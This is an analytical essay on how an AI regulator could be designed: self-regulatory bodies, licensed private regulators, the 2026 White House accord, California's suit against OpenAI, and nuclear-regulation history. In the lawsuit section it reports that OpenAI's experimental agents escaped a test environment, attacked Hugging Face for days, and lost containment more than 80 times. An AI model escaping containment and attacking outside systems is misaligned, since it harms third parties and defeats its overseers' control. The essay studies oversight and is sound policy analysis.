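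Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinised. This is plausible when a rule burdens one developer more than another. But the Nasdaq dealers were rivals too, and none had much reason to complain about a practice that profited them all. AI developers would have just as little reason to complain about breaches of a safety rule that slowed them all down equally. The supervisor's power to prosecute members directly, and to sanction the SRO for neglect, would matter most in those cases.

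The SRO would pay engineers about $1 million a year. Laffont and Tirole counted the prospect of a later job among the main favours a firm can offer an official, and high pay makes that prospect less valuable. High pay would not make staff diligent, and for that Thomas relies on them developing loyalty to the SRO. Engineers on loan from the developers would help draft rules, which would keep the SRO's knowledge current but also give the firms an early say in the rules. Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who could warn the SRO's board directly about new risks. Officers who signed off on evaluations might need a licence from the SRO, which would give them a professional standing that did not depend on one employer.

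A levy on computing providers would fund the SRO. The law would set a minimum and maximum rate, as a percentage of spending on computing. Suppose the SRO employed 200 engineers at 1 million dollars each and spent the same amount again on everything else. If taxable spending on computing were 200 billion dollars a year, a levy of 0.2 per cent would cover the SRO's budget of 400 million. The providers would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold a large part of the budget. However, some developers, including Google, also sell computing and would still pay the levy directly.

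Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency every one of these advantages, but says it never has, whereas it has repeatedly created SROs. He slightly overstates this. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay scales. But its salaries are far below $1 million, and pay is the strongest practical argument for an SRO over an agency.

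The full design needs a statute. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, with an exemption from antitrust law, and make federal contracts conditional on following the resulting standards. This would start sooner, but a developer willing to give up government business could ignore it.

### Objections from Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy

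Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept that a body modelled on FINRA could work but think the proposals leave its hardest problems unsolved. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute. They compare a body paid by developers to test their models with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated. A public majority on the board helps, but they warn of "composition drift", in which public governors acquire new conflicts of interest and the board loses sight of the public's priorities. On a board with FINRA's mix of seats, two such governors would be enough to change control. Thomas's levy partly answers the objection about funding but does little to prevent drift.

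They worry as much about access as about independence. As long as developers grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, even an independent board could evaluate only what the developers chose to show it. Hassabis's proposal begins with a voluntary stage, so the problem would remain until participation became compulsory. Thomas's statute would solve it from the start, if Congress passed it.

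The comparison with FINRA is weakest on secrecy. Nguyen and colleagues observe that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset. An AI body would learn which models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and it would have access to unreleased models from every leading developer. This would make it one of the best targets for foreign spies. If intelligence agencies took control of the body to protect it, the public might learn little from its work, but if it worked too little with them, dangerous capabilities might go unexamined. A single shared body concentrates the risk of espionage, though several evaluators with the same access would give spies more places to break in.

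Measurement is a problem for any AI regulator. An examiner can usually tell from the records whether a broker had a client's permission for a trade, but there is no equally settled way to establish that a model is safe. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them. Evaluators often don't report the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate is weak evidence about a system that its developer keeps changing. Thomas's requirement that models pass a battery of tests could therefore give false assurance. Nguyen and colleagues would instead certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and would describe early results as provisional. The first audits Google proposes would also examine processes, but against standards that each developer had written for itself.

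Their main remedy is to split the work three ways from the beginning:

| Function | Who would do it | Where the money would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Defining "safe" and "tested" | A standards process separate from the developers | Only sources outside the AI industry |
| Building shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks | The developers |
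| Evaluating models | Public-interest institutions, such as the research organisation RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology | Less clear, but developers would make multiyear commitments of money and access together |

The developers could then pay for tools that every evaluator needs without paying for the work of deciding what counts as a pass. Tying money to access would stop a developer from quietly withdrawing either one after an unwelcome finding. The proposal also calls for deciding in advance which findings to publish, which to share only with the developer and which to classify. It would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, because other countries are unlikely to trust an American industry body to judge what is safe.

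The split has drawbacks. Money from outside the industry would come mainly from government appropriations or philanthropy, and Thomas chose a levy because appropriations are unstable. People who can test frontier models are scarce, and three organisations would compete for them. The plan is also much clearer about who measures risk than about who acts on the result. If RAND's evaluators found a model dangerous and its developer disagreed, someone would need the legal power to stop the release, which neither a standards process nor a testing contract provides.

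## The case for several licensed private regulators in competition

A self-regulatory organisation has no rival, so if it becomes slow or lax, developers and the public have no alternative. Some people propose that government instead license several private regulators and let each developer choose one. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed this for AI in 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out the current version. Anthropic would be among the companies regulated.

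### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark think legislatures and agencies are too slow to turn broad goals into technical requirements for AI. Governments therefore tend to leave the details to industry standards bodies, whose engineers end up making political choices, such as what counts as unfair discrimination by an algorithm. Hadfield and Clark propose that government decide what regulation must achieve and that private regulators work out how to achieve it.

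Government would first set the required outcomes, either as numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as principles. Private regulators, whether businesses or non-profits, would get a licence by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes. Each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could switch to another. The regulator could impose requirements and collect fines. Government would keep checking the results and could suspend or revoke a licence. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because all would have to meet the government's outcomes.

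In Hadfield and Clark's example of biological weapons, the government would announce a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license companies whose tests justified "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would define "high confidence", re-examine the companies often at first, and add more specific measures as the science improved.

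The main attraction of competing private regulators is expertise. Investors spend billions on making AI more capable and very little on tools for overseeing it. If developers had to buy oversight, engineers could leave AI companies to found regulators, and investors could back several approaches at once. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) could pay engineers as much, but no competitor would push it to build better tests. A private regulator could also work in several countries, each with its own required outcomes, so governments would not have to agree on a common rulebook.

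The argument that competition reduces capture is weaker. Hadfield and Clark point out that government could watch five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. But there are only about five frontier developers, so five regulators would have one client each on average, and a regulator with one client can hardly afford to upset it. Hadfield and Clark say that competition is hard to sustain where only two or three companies build a type of AI.

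They also expect regulators to expose rivals that cheat. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a second examiner helps because he might reveal what the first has hidden. In a regulatory market, each developer would normally deal with one regulator, so adding regulators would not put more examiners inside each company. A rival would have a motive to expose a lax regulator but could usually test only the models that the lax regulator's clients had released.

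Government would still need to define outcomes, judge the regulators' methods, measure their results, stop one regulator from dominating the market and be willing to revoke licences. This work takes in-house experts and a steady budget. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies before 2008 and the underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as warnings of what happens when government neglects it.

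### Ball's opt-in version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would make joining a private regulator voluntary (Ball, 2025). Dean Ball wrote it while he was a fellow at Fathom, which promotes private AI regulators in state legislatures. He worries that lawyers, doctors, media companies and other groups whose work AI threatens would lobby a single agency to slow the technology down. This pressure could distort policy as badly as capture in the usual sense, though it comes from outside the regulated industry.

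In Ball's plan, a government commission would license private bodies that had technical and legal credibility and were independent of the industry. A developer that opted in would have to meet its chosen body's standards and pass an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue it in tort (the law of civil claims for injury or loss) over harm caused by a customer's misuse of its models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since people who lose money to phone fraud cannot sue the phone company.

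A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so if a model escaped during testing and attacked another company, the victim could still sue.

The private bodies would probably have to hire some people from frontier developers, who might still own shares in their old employers. Ball suggests three possible safeguards: making staff sell such holdings, keeping people with recent frontier-industry jobs off the boards, and capping the share of staff with industry experience. The cap would have the biggest drawback, because few people outside the industry have the necessary skills. Making staff sell their shares removes a direct financial interest but still lets the body hire experts.

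To protect the system from political interference, Ball would deny the commission broad power to write rules. It could therefore revoke a lax body's licence but, unlike the supervisor in Thomas's SRO, could not write a better standard itself.

The plan also depends on developers fearing lawsuits enough to join. Ball would accept a narrower liability shield, such as one covering only incidents with less than $500 million of property damage. Above that level, the law might presume that the developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. The narrower shield is better suited to catastrophic risk, because victims of the worst incidents could still sue, but it gives developers less reason to join.

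### What happened to the state and federal bills

American bills usually call these private bodies independent verification organisations. California's SB 813 initially resembled Ball's plan. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a version that gave civil immunity for harms caused by an AI product if a private body chosen by the state's Attorney General had certified it. By July 2026 the bill no longer included this immunity. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), it would instead have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards. Fathom sponsored the bill, and several technology trade associations opposed it.

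The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September does not create a commission either. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating verification organisations. These organisations may charge developers market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or lapses in cybersecurity. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues a developer, an audit counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

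Developers therefore have little to gain from hiring a verification organisation, and the law does not require them to. The software trade group BSA called the framework premature, partly because California has no general requirement for AI audits. That objection has some force, since a designation is worth little without customers, but laws in other states may create demand. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes that Illinois passed a law in July requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year.

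Virginia also retreated from its plan to license verification organisations. LegiList's *SB 384* (2026) summarises the original bill, but the law that Virginia adopted in April only orders a study of whether such a system is feasible, as Tech Jacks Solutions explains. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* proposed a similar licence.

A US House discussion draft of June 2026 included a licence for independent verification organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026). Congress has not passed this draft or the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, which also rely on private testers.

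### How to pay a private regulator

A private regulator will work hard only if it is rewarded for it, whatever the law requires. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this with a mathematical model of 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies, in which government sets the regulators' rewards.

Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. Companies see this choice before deciding whether to develop AI safely. A company that skips safety work moves faster and is more likely to win the market. But it risks a disaster, and a diligent regulator may catch it and slow it down. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only when their regulator is diligent. Over time, regulators and companies copy whichever of their peers earn the most.

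The regulator's choice matters most for companies that are safe only under a diligent regulator. In the paper's main example, diligence costs a regulator 1 unit, a lax regulator never catches anyone, and the government's reward is 1.2 units per company. The regulator's profit then depends on how government pays the reward:

| When government pays | Diligent regulator | Lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
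| Always | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Only when the regulator catches an unsafe company | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Always, but it takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0 |

Flat pay fails because a lax regulator earns the same amount without paying for good tests. A bounty for catching unsafe companies also fails, because a diligent regulator deters unsafe behavior and so has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. Regulators then stop investing in good tests, and companies go back to neglecting safety.

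The third scheme works because it pays regulators for deterring unsafe behavior as well as detecting it. A diligent regulator keeps its reward when every company is safe, while a lax one loses it. The reward only has to exceed the extra cost of diligence, which is 1 here. Some regulators still stay lax in the model, because if companies become safe regardless of who regulates them, a lax regulator also keeps its reward and earns 1.2, compared with 0.2 for a diligent one. Regulators then become less diligent until some companies are unsafe again.

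The calculation assumes that government always discovers when a regulator has missed an unsafe company. If it discovers only a share d of these cases, a lax regulator earns 1.2 × (1 − d) on average, and a diligent one earns more only if d is above about 83 per cent. Raising the reward to 2 lowers the threshold to 50 per cent. Government can therefore make up for weaker monitoring by paying more, but it still needs people who can find the faults that private regulators miss.

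Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government regulator that was equally good at detection. The government regulator deterred more unsafe behaviour, but the market did better overall because its regulators were less strict where the risks were worth taking. This is a weak argument for using a market at the frontier, because they also found that excessive regulation matters much less when an AI disaster would do great harm to outsiders.

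The model leaves out capture. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that if being first to market is valuable enough, a company could offer a regulator more than the government does. They think a company would find it harder to win over many regulators than one. Companies in the model also do not choose their regulators, so the model cannot show whether they would choose lenient ones.

### Whether developers would choose the most lenient regulator

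A developer that chooses its own regulator has a reason to pick one that is quick and easy to satisfy. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators that are likely to judge them favourably. American banks face the same temptation because they can change supervisors by changing their charters. In an Indian experiment, auditors reported pollution more honestly once factories no longer chose or paid them.

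Ball's answer is that if a private body loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would then avoid a lax body, because it could lose its own protection after another client's disaster. But this also makes the penalty hard to use. If one body certified three of the five frontier developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, including any that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious misconduct, so a body that was only slightly too lenient would probably keep its licence.

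Hadfield and Clark rely more on checking outcomes. This should work well for car accidents or bank fraud, which happen often enough to measure, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year under careful oversight and 1 per cent under lax oversight. A lax regulator with five clients would still have about a 78 per cent chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe, compared with 98 per cent for a careful one. The government could therefore learn very little from a clean record about how careful a regulator is.

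Government could instead retest a random sample of the models each regulator had passed and count the serious faults that regulator missed. Hadfield and Clark suggest something similar for drones, with officials trying to break into systems that a private regulator had approved. This would let government measure a regulator's performance before a disaster, and is probably the best answer to the objection. But it requires a government testing team about as good as the private ones, which weakens the claim that the market would supply expertise government lacks.

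Publishing the regulators' findings would let outsiders help check their work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a framework from Anthropic under which independent evaluators would see a developer's full risk report and publish any disagreement with its main claims. A lenient evaluator would then have to defend its conclusions in public.

Hadfield and Clark want developers to be able to switch regulators easily, because a regulator that cannot lose clients has little reason to improve. But a developer could then threaten to leave after an unwelcome finding. Their suggested cap on each regulator's market share would stop a lenient regulator from taking every client, but that regulator might still attract the developers that most needed strict oversight. To reduce these problems, a law could allow switching only on fixed dates and pass any unresolved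 findings to the new regulator. It could go further and have government assign developers to regulators, sending more of them to the regulators whose work held up best when retested. Regulators would then compete to satisfy the government rather than the developers.

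## The case against creating a new regulator

Many opponents of a new regulator accept that AI poses risks, but argue that a licensing agency would do harm of its own and that courts, existing agencies and developers can deal with the risks sooner. The Trump administration takes broadly this view, and US federal policy still follows it at the end of 2026.

### Licences and established developers

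Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, made the first argument bluntly in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He compared AI regulation to alcohol prohibition, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because it removed their legal competitors. He cast sincere safety campaigners as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel as the bootleggers. Vice President JD Vance made a milder version of the point at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, saying that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit.

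Stigler's theory of regulation, applied to AI, implies that licensing could favour established developers over newcomers. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a licence costs 20 million dollars a year in staff, tests and lawyers, that is 0.5 per cent of the budget of a developer that spends 4 billion a year, but 20 per cent for a start-up that spends 100 million. Delay is also harder on newcomers, because an established company can keep selling its previous model while it waits for approval, whereas a company waiting to release its first model has nothing to sell.

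A licence that required developers to monitor how people use their models, or to be able to withdraw them, would also in effect forbid publishing model weights, because developers can do neither once a model has been downloaded. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies could make society less safe by concentrating power and creating single points of failure. They would rather strengthen the defences of potential targets, such as computer networks.

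The argument is strongest against a licence that covers every developer. The July text of the FRONTIER Act put its heaviest duties on companies with billions in revenue, so a start-up would not face them until it had grown very large. At the frontier, the cost of computing already keeps out nearly everyone, so a licence would add little to the barrier. The companies' behaviour is also mixed. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, but its president, Greg Brockman, has since given money to a political group that backs industry-friendly policies. An incumbent may want a licence that keeps rivals out but oppose a regulator strict enough to stop its own releases.

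Opponents also say that a new agency would lock today's assumptions into law. Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938 for a young airline industry and did not begin to dismantle its controls on fares and routes until the late 1970s. AI changes much faster than air travel did. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that after the White House meeting in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in a report from the House's AI task force. An agency built around that report, which was less than two years old, would now be enforcing rules that the Speaker considers out of date.

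That is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute, but a weaker reason not to have an agency, since officials with the discretion Wills recommends could change a requirement without waiting for Congress. Opponents can fairly reply that they object to this discretion because it makes the agency worth lobbying.

### Courts, existing agencies and voluntary promises

The second argument is that much of the necessary law already exists. The Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, and its reviewers know how a missed tumour can harm a patient. Road safety officials can order the recall of a faulty self-driving system. Neither regulator needs a new statute, and each knows more about its field than a general AI agency would. Courts can also award damages for harms that no agency foresaw.

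According to Duball, President Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into AI models because they are so complex. He praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse. His adviser David Sacks wrote on X in May that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", as quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Sacks was complaining about state legislatures as well as the federal government.

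Knowing how a model is used helps most when the harm comes from that use. The incidents of summer 2026 happened while companies were still testing the models, before any hospital, carmaker or bank had bought them. No sector regulator has the job of checking how a developer contains an unreleased model. The complexity Trump describes also weakens his conclusion, because if outsiders can't understand the models, officials will struggle to tell whether the self-policing works.

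### The accord of 29 September

In place of a regulator, the federal government has a set of promises. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (later statements list Musk's company as SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

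1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

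The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. This is in tension with the incumbents argument, because it lets six large companies write the industry's standards without start-ups or the public taking part.

The signatories and the administration disagree about how much the accord settles. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start. The accord's text allows that Congress or regulators may eventually codify the measures.

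Jay Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, follows up the accord. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen's firm. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the force had adopted its charter. It began by telling developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

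The accord itself contained no dates. In early December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan lists:

| Deadline | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor and published a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, convened independent board members to check compliance |

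Each company chooses its own auditor and pays for the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help a developer design its controls and then audit them. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but she is right about the gap.

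The accord also acknowledges that what an auditor sees will depend largely on the contract. Desai warns that an auditor may agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a broad endorsement. The auditor must judge whether the company's controls work, not whether the model is safe enough to release, and it reports to a committee of the company's own board.

The schedule has no penalties for a company that misses a date, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, and Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and still have no findings a year later. A public promise has some legal force, because a company that says its controls are working when they are not may face a claim for deception, but that risk also gives its lawyers a reason to keep the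 promises vague.

The accord does support the claim about speed. The companies should have auditors within about five months of July's worst incident, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. There is less reason to be confident in the internal teams. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI already had staff who saw the danger but no one willing and able to overrule the executives. The accord gives that task to the board committee, whose only deadline is to try to meet once.

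### California's suit against OpenAI

The best test of existing law so far began on 16 November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

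California Attorney General Bonta did not need an AI statute to sue OpenAI. He relies on the state's unfair competition law, which covers misleading statements to the public, and on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state act against a danger to the community. He wants the court to order OpenAI to remove the danger and pay penalties. OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

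Opponents of a new agency can reasonably count this as a success, because an elected official with general powers brought a case four months after the attack without waiting for the White House or Congress. Private claimants have also filed a class action over the same attack. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering, and cited uncertainty about which laws would apply.

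The case also shows how little a court may learn. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. In response to subpoenas, it allegedly supplied public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. An examiner inside the company could have asked about the first escape soon after it happened, whereas Bonta is arguing over documents after an attack that the victim discovered.

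Penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted only the 80 incidents, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted every Californian OpenAI had misled, the maximum could be billions of dollars, though judges have wide discretion to award less. An injunction could matter more, since it could change how OpenAI tests its models, but a judge without technical staff would then have to supervise technical work.

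Courts can also be slow. In California's best-known nuisance case, local governments sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and the companies did not settle until 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but only if someone already knows what order to request.

### What happened to Fable 5

The events of June cast doubt on an assumption behind these arguments, that a country without an AI regulator leaves developers to the courts and their own promises. Early that month Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The arrangement was voluntary and, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), gave the government no authority to block a launch. The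 Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls that month to force Anthropic to disable Fable 5, which it had already released. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations, according to Thomas.

So officials stopped a model without any AI licensing law. They used the export control law of 2018, which Congress wrote for other purposes and which exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary requirements for public comment and court review. A licensing agency would normally have to publish its standards, give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court. When officials and a company negotiate informally, rivals and the public have no reliable way to learn what the company offered or why officials relented.

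The sums involved make favours tempting. Suppose a developer loses $10 million a day while its model is suspended. An official who can end the suspension ten days early can save it $100 million, so the developer has a strong reason to please him, whether by praising the administration, dropping a public criticism or hiring someone he recommends. The arrangement is dangerous as soon as a developer suspects that its rivals might do such favours, even if none of them has.

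Thomas sees the episode as an argument for a formal regime. He calls the government's actions "episodic, reactive" and says that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thinks the improvised approach is working. But developers' dissatisfaction can support either side, because a developer may want clear rules to protect it from sudden orders or may want fewer orders.

Opponents of a regulator can answer that the Fable 5 episode shows what officials do with power over AI models, and that Congress should not give them more. The restrictions on Fable 5 were at least temporary, whereas under a licensing law every model would start out blocked and each developer would need the government's goodwill before every release. This objection is serious, and it is stronger if the president can fire the agency's head at will.

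The export-control power used against Fable 5 already exists, and declining to create an agency leaves it in place. Opponents of a new regulator who fear official discretion should therefore want Congress to limit the use of export controls against American models, or at least to require published reasons and a quick court hearing, but they seldom call for this. Supporters need the same limits in their statute, because otherwise a president who dislikes the regulator's decision can use export controls to go around it.

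## Whether one body can both promote an industry and keep it safe

All three 2026 bills would put an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. The department also promotes American business, so it would have a dual mandate, a duty both to promote an industry and to keep it safe.

The danger exists even when nobody offers favours. In the earlier example based on Laffont and Tirole's model, the reward for honesty had to exceed 20, half the value of a favour worth 40. Suppose the examiner's own department also wants the product on sale, and he would lose credit with his superiors, worth 30 to him, if he stopped it. Hiding the fault is now worth 70 to him if nobody else finds it, so the reward has to exceed 35. Limits on gifts or later jobs would not reduce the extra 15, because the added pressure comes from his employer.

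The United States and Japan each had one body both promote nuclear power and keep it safe, and the United States did the same for offshore drilling. Both governments later broke up these bodies, with mixed results.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run what was then a government monopoly. A 1954 law let private companies build reactors and gave the AEC three jobs, which its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists as continuing the weapons programme, promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the AEC tried to ensure safety without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry".

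An early test came in 1956, when a group of companies asked to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The AEC's advisory committee of safety experts said it had too little information to conclude that the reactor would be safe there. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway and kept the committee's report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the committee to review every power reactor and publish its reports. Part of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.

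By then utilities were ordering reactors several times larger than any in operation, which made emergency cooling more important. In small-scale tests around 1970, the emergency water failed to reach a mock reactor core. The head of the AEC's reactor research had favoured work on a new type of reactor over safety research on the type utilities were buying. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its cooling rules. The AEC tightened the rules in 1973, lowering the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

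Critics said that letting the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promote and regulate nuclear power was "like letting the fox guard the henhouse", according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016), which investigates industrial accidents. In 1974 Congress gave safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to a body that later became part of the Energy Department. No disaster forced the change. After the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon wanted a separate regulator partly because it might license reactors faster, while the AEC's critics wanted one that would be stricter.

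The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff and most of its rules. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, so they recovered. The NRC did not make sure that operators of similar reactors learned of the mistake. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made much the same mistake with their reactor at nearly full power, and about half the core melted. A presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that, four years after the split, some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC.

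The Three Mile Island accident probably changed the NRC more than the split had. The Chemical Safety Board describes a 1980 reorganisation that expanded safety inspections, strengthened a separate enforcement office and collected the NRC's findings on each operator in a public report. Critics have since accused the NRC of excessive caution. In 2024 Congress told it to adopt a mission statement committing it not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, which shows that a legislature can restore part of a promotional duty without merging agencies. Since 2025 the White House has also taken much closer control of the NRC.

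### Japan's regulators and Fukushima

Japan kept the two duties together for longer. From 2001 its main nuclear safety regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The ministry also promoted nuclear power, and its officials rotated between promotional and regulatory posts. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed NISA's work but had few powers of its own.

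In 2000, shortly before NISA opened, an engineer told the ministry that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had falsified inspection records. Officials passed his name to TEPCO, and the public did not learn of the falsification until 2002. NISA also helped the industry win public support. In 2011 an outside panel found that NISA officials had encouraged utilities to send their own people to public meetings to speak in favour of nuclear projects.

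In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which reported in July 2012. It called the accident man-made and described how the operators had shaped the rules:

- Regulators told operators that they need not plan for a long loss of all power, and then asked the operators to write the justification for this.
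- NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA did not order TEPCO to act.
- Operators were supposed to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines by 2009. TEPCO privately moved its own deadline to 2016, and NISA let the work slip.
- After the attacks of September 2001, the United States required plants to prepare for the loss of large areas of a site. NISA knew of these measures but did not pass them on to the operators. The commission thought that they might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them.

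The operators feared that stricter rules would force them to shut plants down and would help opponents who were suing them. NISA had already declared the same plants safe, so a new rule that implied otherwise would have hurt it too. The operators also knew far more than the officials, who seldom stayed in one post long enough to become experts. The commission concluded that the regulators had become captive to the operators, which it called "regulatory capture". Its evidence meets much of Carpenter and Moss's strict test, because it covers both what the operators wanted and how they got it.

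NISA's place in the ministry made this easier but was only part of the problem. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which sat outside the ministry, accepted the same assumption about power cuts. Any regulator that has publicly approved a plant has some reason to resist evidence that the approval was wrong.

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. It is attached to the Environment Ministry, but its five commissioners make its decisions. The prime minister appoints them with the Diet's consent. The law barred the authority's staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, with exceptions in the first five years. It also let the authority require operators to bring old plants up to new standards. Most of the authority's first employees came from the bodies it replaced.

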